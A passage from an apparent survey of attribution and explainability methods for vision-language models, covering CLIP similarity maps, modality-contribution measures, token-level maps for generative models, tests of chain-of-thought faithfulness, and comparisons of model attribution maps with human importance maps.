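| Raw attention | 61.3 | 54.2 | 38.3 | 32.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.1 | 59.2 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| Rollout | 58.6 | 57.2 | 32.1 | 39.3 |

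The lead over the 2020 method is less than two points throughout. One reason is that LXMERT can answer many questions without the image. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) measured an accuracy of 31% with the image deleted and 8% with the question deleted, which limits how much removing image regions can lower accuracy. For VisualBERT, which has a single sequence and needs only the self-attention rule, the curves are close to those of the 2020 method, with a clearer lead in the text tests.

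The advantage was larger on DETR, an object detector in which learned queries, one for each possible object, draw information from the image through cross-attention. Chefer and colleagues turned the map for each detected object into a mask and compared it with the object's true outline in 5,000 photographs. Average precision was 13.1, against 7.2 for the 2020 method, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. Without the normalisation, it fell to 11.7. These scores, which measure localisation rather than faithfulness, are low even though Chefer and colleagues relaxed the required overlap from 50% to 20% and left out small objects.

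### Explaining a CLIP similarity score

CLIP has no cross-attention to follow, only the cosine similarity of an image vector F_I and a text vector F_T:

S = F_I · F_T / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖)

Comparing each patch's final token with the caption vector, the most obvious way to map this score, may not show which patches contributed to it. The image vector comes from the class token, so training never compared the final patch tokens with any text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, describe earlier reports of the counter-intuitive result that background patches match the caption better than the object does.

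CLIP's attention weights are extremely sparse, so a map built from them marks a few isolated patches, whether or not they lie on the object. Grad-CAM highlighted points unrelated to the caption when applied at an earlier layer, as is done with other ViTs. On ImageNet photographs, the peak of the map fell on the object in only 12% of cases for raw attention, 18% for Grad-CAM and 47% for the four-matrix method of Chefer and colleagues.

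Grad-ECLIP works at the last attention layer, where the class token collects the patches' value vectors. The score of patch p is

Hₚ = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λₚ vₚ_c)

Here vₚ_c is entry c of the patch's value vector, and w_c is the gradient of the similarity with respect to the same entry of the class token's attention output. Zhao and colleagues set λₚ by rescaling the matching scores to run from 0 to 1, because the attention weights are too sparse to be useful. With matching scores of 10, 8 and 0, softmax gives attention weights of 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, while rescaling gives 1, 0.8 and 0. Rescaling makes the middle patch clearly visible, but gives it far more weight than it had in CLIP's own calculation.

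The peak of Grad-ECLIP's map fell on the object in 89% of images. Zhao and colleagues also measured classification accuracy as they removed or restored up to half of the pixels. Grad-ECLIP beat the four-matrix method on both deletion (0.246 against 0.336, where lower is better) and insertion (0.384 against 0.361, where higher is better). CLIPSurgery, which alters CLIP's structure to get cleaner similarity maps, nearly matched Grad-ECLIP on insertion (0.383) but did worse on deletion (0.312).

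The clean maps are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues run the attention layer with a single head, although CLIP has several. With the original heads, the maps also highlighted some of the context around the object. CLIP may well have used that context, in which case the cleaner map is more plausible but less faithful.

Another approach divides the similarity among CLIP's components. Because of the skip connections, the image vector, and therefore the similarity, is approximately a sum of contributions from all layers. In an image-retrieval test, adding up maps from all 12 layers instead of using only the last one lowered the insertion score minus the deletion score from 0.033 to −0.147, although the sum ought to be more complete. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise from the early layers. Gandelsman and colleagues identified the roles of individual attention heads in the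 image encoder, according to *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024).

### Pairs of image regions and words

A Grad-ECLIP map for "white horse" highlights a horse even when no horse in the photograph is white. The map shows which parts of the image support the caption as a whole, but not which word they support.

Moeller and colleagues assign a score to every pair of an image patch and a word. They start from the interaction term in the red-boat example, with a black image and a caption of padding tokens as the empty inputs. CLIP's encoders do not exchange information, so integrated gradients can run through each one separately. This divides the image vector into one part gₚ per patch and the text vector into one part h_w per word. Multiplying out the product of the two sums gives

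(Σₚ gₚ) · (Σ_w h_w) = Σₚ Σ_w gₚ · h_w

and each term gₚ · h_w is the attribution of one pair. Apart from numerical error, the pairs add up to the interaction term. They add up to the whole similarity only if the empty inputs have almost no similarity to anything.

Suppose the caption is "a dog beside a boat" and the image has one patch for each:

| | "dog" | "boat" | Total for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
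| Dog patch | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Boat patch | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total for the word | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

An ordinary image map shows only the right-hand column, and a word map shows only the bottom row. If a model matched "dog" with the boat and "boat" with the dog, the two middle columns would swap places but every total would stay the same, so the mistake would be visible only in the individual pairs.

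CLIP mostly links words to the right objects. In COCO photographs whose captions mention two different objects, Moeller and colleagues found a positive attribution between a word and its own object in 97.1% of cases. The attribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%, so a mismatch often lowers the similarity score rather than leaving it unchanged. They also replaced the word for one object in each of 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one. In 95.2% of cases, this lowered both the similarity and the attribution between the changed word and the object's region.

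For OpenAI's CLIP, the map for a word peaked inside its object's box in 79% of COCO cases, compared with 63% for a version that other researchers trained on the public LAION dataset. Further training on COCO captions, without location labels, raised the LAION version to 83%. About half of the clear failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. A map that highlights the field for the word "bat" may still be faithful to the model, because training on captions of whole scenes does little to make CLIP distinguish the two.

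Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, argue that pairs of a patch and a word are not enough, since two patches or two words can also interact. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets M of patches and words and fits the similarity with

v(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where the sums run over the visible tokens and pairs of tokens. This is LIME's approach with pair terms added. The user sets the probability that a token stays visible, and a high value keeps the images closer to ordinary photographs. Because CLIP encodes images and texts separately, 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions give a million similarities from only 2,000 encoder runs.

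Baniecki and colleagues tested the methods on grids of four ImageNet photographs, with captions naming one to four of the objects. The score is the share of attribution with the correct sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative between that word and the others. A random map scores 0.25. With four objects, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.28, Shapley values for single tokens 0.37, FIxLIP up to 0.86, and Moeller and colleagues' method 0.92. Single-token maps cannot do well on this test because they do not represent which word belongs to which picture. FIxLIP did better than Moeller and colleagues' method on insertion and deletion, which do not depend on pairing in this way, probably because it includes single tokens and pairs within one modality.

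In one photograph, FIxLIP's strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the written word "dollar". The caption was correct, but CLIP had apparently matched it to the image partly by spelling. Such explanations take a lot of computation. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million similarity values for each one. A ViT-B/16 model with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, too many for a person to inspect without first selecting some.

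### How much each modality contributes

MM-SHAP reduces an explanation to a single number, the share of a prediction that comes from the text. It computes a Shapley value φⱼ for every text token and image patch, hiding text behind a mask token and patches behind black. It then takes

text share = Σ_text |φⱼ| / Σ_all |φⱼ|

If two words have values of 0.3 and −0.1 and two patches have 0.1 each, the text share is 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%. Because the share uses absolute values, a word counts as used even if it lowered the score.

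Earlier studies removed or swapped either the image or the text and measured the drop in accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank object that this method misses cases where the image led the model to a wrong answer, since the answer is wrong with or without the image. The method also fails when the task is to spot a mismatched caption, because a model that correctly rejects the pair will also reject it when the image is missing. Two such studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the image or the text matters more, and LXMERT was the only model they had in common.

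When COCO captions matched their images, the text share was 50% for CLIP, 36% for LXMERT and 57–64% for four versions of ALBEF, a model that first encodes the two inputs separately and then fuses them. Models can rely more on either the image or the text. The share also depends on the input, and LXMERT's rose to 63% when the captions were random.

CLIP's even balance may partly follow from its design. Shapley values split an interaction equally between the modalities, as Hasić and colleagues point out, and CLIP's score is a product of an image vector and a text vector. In the red-boat example, each modality would get 1.5, the same as in a model that added 1.5 from each with no interaction between them. A 50% share therefore doesn't show that a model relates the text to the image. The share also doesn't measure how well a model performs. The version of ALBEF trained for question answering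 had a text share of 63%, which looks unremarkable, but it accepted every random COCO caption as a match.

The total for each modality also depends on its number of tokens. If 180 video frames have absolute values of 0.01 each, they add up to 1.8, while ten words at 0.1 each add up to only 1. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by cutting the image into roughly as many patches as there are text tokens. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) reports both the total and the average per frame or word for six video models, using 50 to 60 questions from each of four datasets. Video contributed less than its equal share of the total in every model except VideoLLaMA3, which received up to 180 frames. Even in that model, individual frames contributed much less than individual words.

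Later measurements mostly find that models rely heavily on text. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied MM-SHAP to four models that generate answers, averaging the image and text shares over the words of each answer. On 100 questions about photographs, the text share was between 85% and 97%. The text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers, so the image mattered more for the explanation than for the answer.

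*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) instead computes Shapley values from accuracy, by corrupting the video, sound or text. On real recordings, text had a higher value than video for both Gemini 2.5 (0.27 versus 0.14) and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni (0.21 versus 0.14). But this measure has the weakness that Parcalabescu and Frank criticised, and its values are not comparable with MM-SHAP's.

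Hasić and colleagues report the interaction between image and text as a separate, signed term instead of splitting it between the two. They also replace black patches and masked words with realistic edits that change the model's prediction. To test the method where the answer was known, they paired pictures of digits with text records containing another number, and trained one classifier to predict the digit and another to predict the number in the text. The method identified the correct modality for every input they tested. This test was easy because each classifier needed only one modality. On real data, the three terms (image, text and interaction) still depend on which edits the search finds.

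## Attribution in vision-language models that write answers

A classifier returns one score to explain, but a model that writes an answer makes a separate prediction for every word, and each prediction has its own attribution map. When a model writes the caption "a cat on a banana tree", it uses different parts of the photograph to predict "cat" and "banana".

Each word the model writes also becomes input for later ones. Suppose a model writes that a man is wearing a cap with a badge, then concludes that he is a police officer. The conclusion may rely on the word "badge" and hardly at all on the patches that show the badge. A map of the patches that directly affect the word "officer" would then be almost blank, even though the model might never have reached that answer without the badge patches.

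Generation also complicates faithfulness tests, because a model may write something different when part of the image is hidden. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, conclude that this makes deletion and insertion tests invalid for generated text. Most other researchers keep the original response fixed and measure how probable its words remain when the image changes. But the model can still use earlier words in the response to predict later ones. If "badge" is already written, hiding the badge in the image may barely lower the probability of "officer". It should lower the probability of "badge" itself, so scoring the whole response can detect a loss that scoring only the last word might miss.

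### Token activation maps

Li and colleagues compute a token activation map (TAM) for each word. They start with a class activation map over the patches' final features, using the word in place of the class and setting negative scores to zero.

Maps for related words tend to look alike. In one photograph, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate, which the model had already mentioned. TAM therefore averages the maps of all earlier words, giving more weight to those most relevant to the current word. It subtracts this average, multiplied by a factor s fitted by least squares, from the current word's map, then filters out isolated specks.

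Take one patch that shows a plate and another that shows a fork. If the raw map for "fork" is [3, 4] and the average of the earlier maps is [4, 2], then

s = (3 × 4 + 4 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 1

The subtraction leaves [−1, 2], which becomes [0, 2], and the plate disappears from the map. This is an improvement if the plate's score was only left over from the earlier word. But forks often lie next to plates, and a model may use the plate to recognise the fork, in which case the cleaner map omits real evidence.

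Li and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases because they measure plausibility, as they acknowledge. Their score combines how well a noun's map overlaps the object's outline with how little a map highlights for words such as "is". For Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO photographs, TAM raised the score from 30.1 to 39.1. The second part of the score assumes that function words need no visual evidence, but Shen (2025) reports in *GLIMPSE* that such words often have clear and meaningful maps.

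### One map for a whole answer

Shen's method, GLIMPSE, combines the maps for all the words in an answer into one map. For each word, it multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients, as Chefer and colleagues did. It gives more weight to attention heads that concentrate on positions with positive gradients, and to layers that are deeper or have larger gradients. It then averages the word maps, weighting each by the model's confidence in the word times the word's relevance to the question.

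For instance, a word with confidence 0.9 and relevance 0.4 gets a weight of 0.36, and one with confidence 0.5 and relevance 0.2 gets 0.10. If these were the only two words, they would contribute 78% and 22% of the map. In one of Shen's examples, a model listed the food on a table and wrongly included noodles. Its confidence in that word was low, so the word had little influence on the combined map. This makes the map a better summary of the answer, but a developer tracing the error would need the separate map for "noodles".

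Shen compared GLIMPSE with human importance maps from the VQA-HAT dataset, using the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and found a rank correlation of 0.250. The method of Chefer and colleagues reached 0.171 when restricted to the last 12 layers, but −0.153 when it used all of them. GLIMPSE's correlation fell to −0.167 without its extra weight for deeper layers. An earlier study found −0.20 with another attribution method and another model, and concluded that such models attend to different parts of the image than people do. Shen's results suggest that the correlation depends heavily on the attribution method.

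They do not show that the map with the highest agreement is the most faithful, especially because Shen reports the settings that gave the best results. In one case, a model correctly identified a clay tennis court. People had looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the surface and the lines, which are sensible evidence for the answer.

GLIMPSE also beat the other methods on deletion and insertion, but the human maps did better still. When Shen restored up to 30% of the patches, the insertion score was 0.424 for GLIMPSE and 0.502 for the human maps. The regions people chose therefore mattered to the model, and GLIMPSE missed some of them. The human maps may also have benefited from being smooth, as blurring helped in the retraining tests.

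### Searching for regions with EAGLE

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, rank image regions by a greedy search. Their method, EAGLE, needs only the model's output probabilities. It scores a set S of regions by

F(S) = Σₜ [pₜ(only S visible) + 1 − pₜ(S hidden)]

where pₜ is the probability of word t in the original response. The first term rewards regions that are sufficient for the word, and the rest rewards regions that are necessary. If a word has probability 0.7 when only S is visible and 0.2 when S is hidden, it contributes 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. Ranking 64 regions takes 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 such evaluations.

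EAGLE also estimates whether a word depends on the image or on language habits. It restores the regions in ranked order and adds up how far the word's probability rises above its lowest value. If the probability of "boat" goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9, the total is 0 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. A word that stays at 0.95 gets 0. Chen and colleagues use the whole curve because a word's probability can rise and then fall, which comparing only the full and empty images would miss.

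This measure treats the earlier words as given. In "a sailing boat on the water", the word "water" may seem to come from language alone, even if the model wrote "boat" because of the image. A low total therefore rules out direct visual evidence for a word, but not visual evidence that influenced it through the earlier words.

For image captions, EAGLE improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 20.0% on insertion and 13.4% on deletion. For answers to questions, the reported gains of 20.6% and 8.1% cover only words whose score changed markedly when the image was masked. Over whole answers, insertion improved by 2.6% to 9.0%. Image attribution can explain less of a whole answer because much of it depends on the question and the preceding words.

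EAGLE also beat TAM in a direct comparison on single words. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, EAGLE's insertion score was 0.811 against TAM's 0.577, and its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.213 against 0.317. These metrics favour EAGLE somewhat, since its search optimises nearly the same quantities they measure. EAGLE took more than seven minutes per map, while TAM took five seconds.

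This kind of search can also look for regions that mislead a model. In one photograph, a fork partly covered a spoon, and InternVL3.5 failed to recognise the spoon until Chen and colleagues hid the head of the fork. Gu and colleagues used TRACE, the region search described earlier, to correct 94.4% of one model's wrong answers about which objects were present and 96.0% of another's, with a single mask per image. Chen and colleagues' search requires the correct answer, because it looks for regions that affect the probability of that answer.

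### Following evidence through the reasoning

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses VTRACE to trace a late word back through the earlier words that led to it, which none of these three methods was designed to do. VTRACE builds a matrix of contributions between all pairs of tokens, adds up every path through it, and adjusts the balance between image and text.

The matrix covers the image patches, the question and the written response in order. In each layer, attention adds a vector Δⱼ to token j. This vector is a weighted sum of vectors fᵢ from earlier tokens. VTRACE subtracts from each input token's fᵢ the average for its own modality, image or text, which leaves the part f̃ᵢ that distinguishes the token from others of its kind. The direct contribution of token i to token j is then

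Wᵢⱼ = meanₗ ( [Σₕ αⱼᵢ (f̃ᵢ · Δⱼ)]⁺ / ‖Δⱼ‖ )

where the mean runs over layers, the sum runs over heads and α is the attention weight. A token scores highly if token j gives it a lot of attention and its vector points the same way as the total update. Because ⁺ sets negative values to zero, evidence against a word disappears. The matrix also leaves out the small networks that process each token separately.

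VTRACE divides W by its largest entry to get Ŵ. The entries of Ŵ² then add up all two-step paths between tokens, those of Ŵ³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total over all paths is

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

where γ sets how much longer paths count and is 1 by default. The sum is finite because every step leads to a later token, so a path through T tokens has at most T − 1 steps. The closed form follows from multiplying I + γŴ + … + (γŴ)ᵀ⁻¹ by I − γŴ, where the exponent T − 1 is the longest possible path. All the terms cancel except I. One matrix inversion therefore replaces a count of every path.

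A made-up example shows why the number of paths matters. It compares two patches as evidence for the answer "officer":

| Path to the answer | Cap patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Through "badge" | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0 |
| Through "wearing" | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Strongest single path | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| All paths | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The background ranks first by direct contribution and by the strongest path, but the cap ranks first when all paths are combined. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in a real photograph of an officer. The cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd by all paths together.

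The totals are useful for ranking but are not shares of the evidence. If 20 words lie between a patch and the answer, and every link has a weight of 0.2, the paths add up to 0.2 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 7.7, compared with 0.2 for the direct link. Multiplying the weights also assumes that a word passes on everything it has received in equal proportion. The word "badge" may carry information about the cap's colour that does not affect the step to "officer", but the colour would still receive credit.

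VTRACE gives each token a single score by multiplying its outgoing total by one plus its incoming total. A patch that receives 0.5 from earlier tokens and passes 0.4 to the answer scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so it also gets credit for evidence that only passes through it.

### Balancing image and text

When a single ranking covers both image patches and words, the words tend to rank highest. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods ranked no image patch among their top ten tokens. Many of those tokens were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. VTRACE corrects this imbalance by measuring how much the log-probability of the original response falls when it masks the image, the text, or both.

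If the drops are 2 for the image, 3 for the text and 6 for both, the Shapley values are

image: ½ × (2 + 6 − 3) = 2.5

text: ½ × (3 + 6 − 2) = 3.5

Each value is again an average over the two possible orders. For example, masking the image lowers the score by 2 before the text is masked and by 6 − 3 = 3 afterwards.

VTRACE then multiplies all the image scores by the same factor so that the ratio of the image total to the text total is 2.5 to 3.5. If the image scores add up to 10 and the text scores to 70, the factor is (2.5 / 3.5) × (70 / 10) = 5, and the image total becomes 50. The ranking of the image patches does not change.

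Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, ranking image patches and question words together. Compared with the strongest of seven other methods, VTRACE's insertion score was 7.1% higher and its deletion score was 18.0% lower. Those seven included AttnLRP and rollout but not EAGLE, GLIMPSE or TAM, so it is unclear how VTRACE compares with those three.

Leaving out one component at a time shows where the gain comes from:

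| Version | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the modality average | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without balancing image and text | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Indirect paths matter most by far. The balancing step adds little, and some of its gain may be circular because the step measures drops in the same response probability that the test uses. The test also scores the whole response, including every intermediate step, so it doesn't isolate the evidence for the final answer.

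VTRACE takes about 0.26 seconds for a full response, which is fast enough for routine use. Yuan and colleagues tested it only on single images and on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Testing explanations that models write themselves

A vision-language model can also explain its answer in words, either through step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought) or through a justification afterwards. This text can name a colour or a rule, which an attribution map cannot. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

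Researchers have three main ways to test this. They can edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, plant a misleading hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or change the evidence and check whether the explanation changes too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) takes the last approach. An image editor removed one object from each photograph, which produced 5,307 pairs of original and edited images from two datasets. Eight open models answered the same question about both versions and explained their answers.

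A simple score counts a failure when the answer changes but neither explanation mentions the object. This score is often close to perfect because answers rarely change. If 10 of 100 answers change and the explanations omit the object in 5 of those cases, the score is 95%, although half of the relevant explanations failed. The study therefore also measures how much the probabilities of all possible answers shift, and correlates this with whether the explanations mention the object. Listing every object in every picture would not raise a model's score on this measure.

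Some explanations left out objects whose removal greatly changed the probabilities, while others mentioned objects whose removal hardly changed them. Justifications written after the answer matched these changes more closely than reasoning written before it. Removing an object had a larger effect than passing the picture through the editor unchanged, so editing artefacts do not explain the results. In a manual check of 141 examples, however, only 88% of the edits and their descriptions were correct.

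### Planted differences between images

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of images with known differences, such as a changed colour, a missing object or a moved object. Of the benchmark's 3,000 pairs, some have a single difference, at three levels of difficulty, and others have two to five.

When the two images had several differences, GLM-4.5V detected that they differed in 92.5% of cases, but its reasoning scored only 58.3 for agreement with the actual differences. The older GPT-4o scored 82.0% and 39.3. Lv and colleagues also asked the models whether the two images were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other in 5.0% of easy cases and 22.8% of hard ones, while the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fell from 23.0% in easy cases to 12.2% in hard ones.

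The reasoning score measures accuracy more than faithfulness in the sense used by Jacovi and Goldberg. If a model misidentifies a red car as blue and bases its answer on that color, an explanation citing blue is faithful but gets a low score. The contradictions are clearer evidence of a problem because they don't depend on whether the model interpreted the image correctly.

Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure, based on attention maps and token activation maps. The model either attended little to the changed region or attended to it but described it wrongly. They also found that attention to the image fades as the reasoning gets longer, which they interpret as a loss of visual information. VTRACE suggests that later words may instead draw on visual information already contained in earlier ones.

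### Predicting the effect of missing evidence

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, avoid interpreting free text. They withhold one of two inputs and ask the model what its answer is, what it would answer with both inputs, and whether the available evidence is sufficient. They then supply the missing input and check the model's responses.

They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks. One was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two were to solve mathematical problems in which the text and the picture contained the same information. The last was to answer questions about driving scenes, with six camera views split into two sets of three. The table gives medians across models and missing inputs.

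| Task | Answers predicted to change | Answers that changed | "Insufficient" warnings followed by a change | Changes preceded by a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 77.6% | 13.9% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 100% | 58.6% |
| Maximum flow in a graph | 0% | 34.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Parity of a function | 0% | 7.4% | 29.4% | 0% |

Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed. For film genres, the models were usually right when they warned that the evidence was insufficient, but they gave no warning before most of the changes. In the mathematical tasks, predicting no change was reasonable because both inputs contained the same information. The models still gave different answers, probably because they read one form of input less well than the other.

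Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which included a sentence saying that models could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that sentence raised the median predicted change for film genres from 10.3% to 32.0% in two models, still well below the actual rate. Asking for a self-report also changed some answers, but the gap remained when Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt format before and after. Most of the models ran without their extended reasoning mode, but the gap was almost the same in two small models that could be tested with it.

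Models' self-reports were also inaccurate about inputs the models had already received. For film genres, the reports implied in 48.8% of cases that the plot summary alone would have produced the same answer and the poster alone would not, but this was true in only 25.5% of cases. Neither input alone reproduced the answer in 38.0% of cases, although the reports implied this in only 14.3%. The self-reports were still informative on the driving questions, which came with labels showing which cameras held the evidence. When a report pointed to a single set of cameras, it was the labelled set 97.3% of the time. When the model was rerun on each set and only one reproduced the answer, that was the labelled set 86.9% of the time.

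### Checking a rationale against a map

In one of Shen's examples, the attribution map did not match the model's written rationale. When asked which sex uses a restroom, the model answered both, because the room contained urinals and sinks. The correct answer was male. GLIMPSE highlighted the sinks and gave little weight to the urinals.

The rationale alone doesn't show whether the urinals affected the answer, although a fluent explanation may persuade a user that they did. The map alone doesn't show whether the model treated the sinks as typical of any restroom or took their style as a sign of a shared one. Even if the map had highlighted the urinals, the model could have recognised them and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

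A researcher can test the rationale directly by editing the image. If removing the urinals changes the probability of the answer, they mattered. If it doesn't, the sinks may have been enough by themselves, so the researcher would also need to try removing only the sinks, and removing both.

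## How closely model maps match the image regions people use

Researchers test whether models and people rely on the same parts of an image by comparing a model's attribution map with a human map of the same image. The result, called map agreement here, depends on how they collect the human map, compute the model's map and score the match.

### Collecting human maps

In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) designed a two-player game, Clicktionary, to find the regions that people need to recognise an object. One player sees a photograph and paints over its most informative parts. The other sees only the painted parts, on an otherwise blank canvas, and types guesses. Once the first player starts, painting continues square by square until the partner names the object, and pairs compete to use as few squares as possible.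 The human importance map gives the average number of painted squares at each pixel.

Clicktionary needs two people online at once, so it produced maps for only a few hundred images. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) introduced ClickMe, in which a CNN replaces the guessing player. The human player knows the object's category and has seven seconds to paint the parts most informative for recognising it. In total, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 2.4 per image. They mostly painted the faces of animals and the distinctive parts of objects, such as wheels and cockpits. ClickMe maps correlate strongly with Clicktionary maps of the same images, which suggests that players did not simply learn to paint what the CNN needed.

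Both games record what players believe is informative, which may differ from what their own vision uses. Linsley and colleagues therefore asked 120 other people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. When the visible parts came from ClickMe maps, accuracy peaked with only 6% of the pixels showing. When the visible parts came from maps of what attracts attention when people view images without a task, accuracy peaked only once the full image was visible. The regions players painted are therefore enough for rapid recognition, and are a better guide to what it uses than regions that merely attract attention.

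VQA-HAT contains human importance maps for questions about images. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer, and asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible while still allowing someone else to answer. A second group answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0% from the originals. People who were not shown the answer sometimes stopped sharpening too early, for example after finding two of three players on a sports field. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that people may also add noise by sharpening regions that turn out to be irrelevant.

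Eye tracking records where people's eyes rest. Software turns each fixation into a blurred spot and adds up the spots to make a fixation map. This method doesn't rely on people's opinions about what matters, but people also look at things that don't help them, and they can use parts of a scene they never look at directly.

### Scoring the match

Most of these studies use rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores in two maps. Suppose a photograph has four patches. A human map ranks them hull, sail, water, sky, and a model's map ranks them water, hull, sail, sky. The ranks differ by 1 for the hull, 1 for the sail, 2 for the water and 0 for the sky. With d as these differences and n as the number of patches, the correlation is

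ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4

The scale runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Only the order of the scores counts, so a map with almost all scores equal can do as well as one with a sharp peak.

People don't agree perfectly with each other, so researchers often divide a model's score by a human ceiling. One way to obtain the ceiling is to split the participants randomly into two halves and correlate the halves' average maps. If that correlation is 0.66 and a model scores 0.33, the model reaches 50% of the ceiling. Other studies correlate the maps of individual people, which are noisier, so their ceilings are lower. This makes the percentages hard to compare across studies.

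A model's score also needs to be compared with the score of a map that ignores the image. People tend to photograph objects near the middle of the frame, and eye-tracking trials often begin with a dot there. A map that marked the centre of every picture had a correlation of 0.46 with the VQA-HAT maps.

### Accuracy and agreement in image classifiers

In the first large comparison, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) correlated the gradient maps of 84 networks with ClickMe maps of the same ImageNet photographs. The split-half agreement between people was 0.66. The best network, a CNN called DenseNet121, reached a correlation of about 0.25, or 38% of the agreement between people.

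Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but its agreement was only 22% of the ceiling, the same as that of a much older design with 63% accuracy. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the average ClickMe map, which is the same for every photograph. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with Clicktionary maps and developed a training method, the neural harmonizer, to counter it.

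*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of models, including vision transformers and models pre-trained on images with text. About 30% classified images as accurately as people. As accuracy increased, agreement with ClickMe maps first rose and then fell steeply. The turning point was a Wide ResNet-50 trained on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training).

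Linsley, Feng and Serre conclude that the most accurate models rely on cues that people don't use, such as background textures. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show which design choices are responsible. The training data and training method helped to predict agreement with people among the less accurate models, but not among the more accurate ones.

The trend could also come partly from the attribution method. Fel and colleagues chose plain gradients because they work on every network without any settings to adjust, but their noisy maps did no better than a random ranking in the retraining tests. If newer networks have noisier gradients, their measured agreement with people would fall even if they used the same regions as older networks. The 2025 comparison used smoothed gradients, which makes noise a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Adversarial training makes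 a network less sensitive to tiny pixel changes and also tends to make its gradient maps cleaner, so a clearer map may explain some of the score of the model at the peak.

### Models that answer questions and describe scenes

In an early test of models that combine images with text, Das and colleagues compared the human maps in VQA-HAT with the attention weights of two question-answering models. The best set of weights had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, while people's maps had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. A program that predicts where people look when they have no task had a correlation of 0.50 with the human maps, although it didn't use the question.

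That program leads mostly because both its maps and the human maps favour the centre of the image. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best model's to 0.11. The model did use the question to some extent, but its correlation was weak. Shen's GLIMPSE maps for Qwen2.5-VL, a far more capable model, did no better on this dataset than the early models' 0.26.

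Such comparisons usually involve models that differ in many ways. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioning models on the same data to separate the effects of the image encoder from those of the decoder, which writes the caption. Each model paired a CNN or ViT encoder with an LSTM or transformer decoder.

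Forty-nine people looked at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it, while their eye movements were recorded. In the description task, 22 of them described the whole scene. In the social task, the other 27 said what someone in the picture was paying attention to. The models wrote captions for the same tasks. Their maps show the decoder's attention weights over 196 image patches, averaged over the words of the caption.

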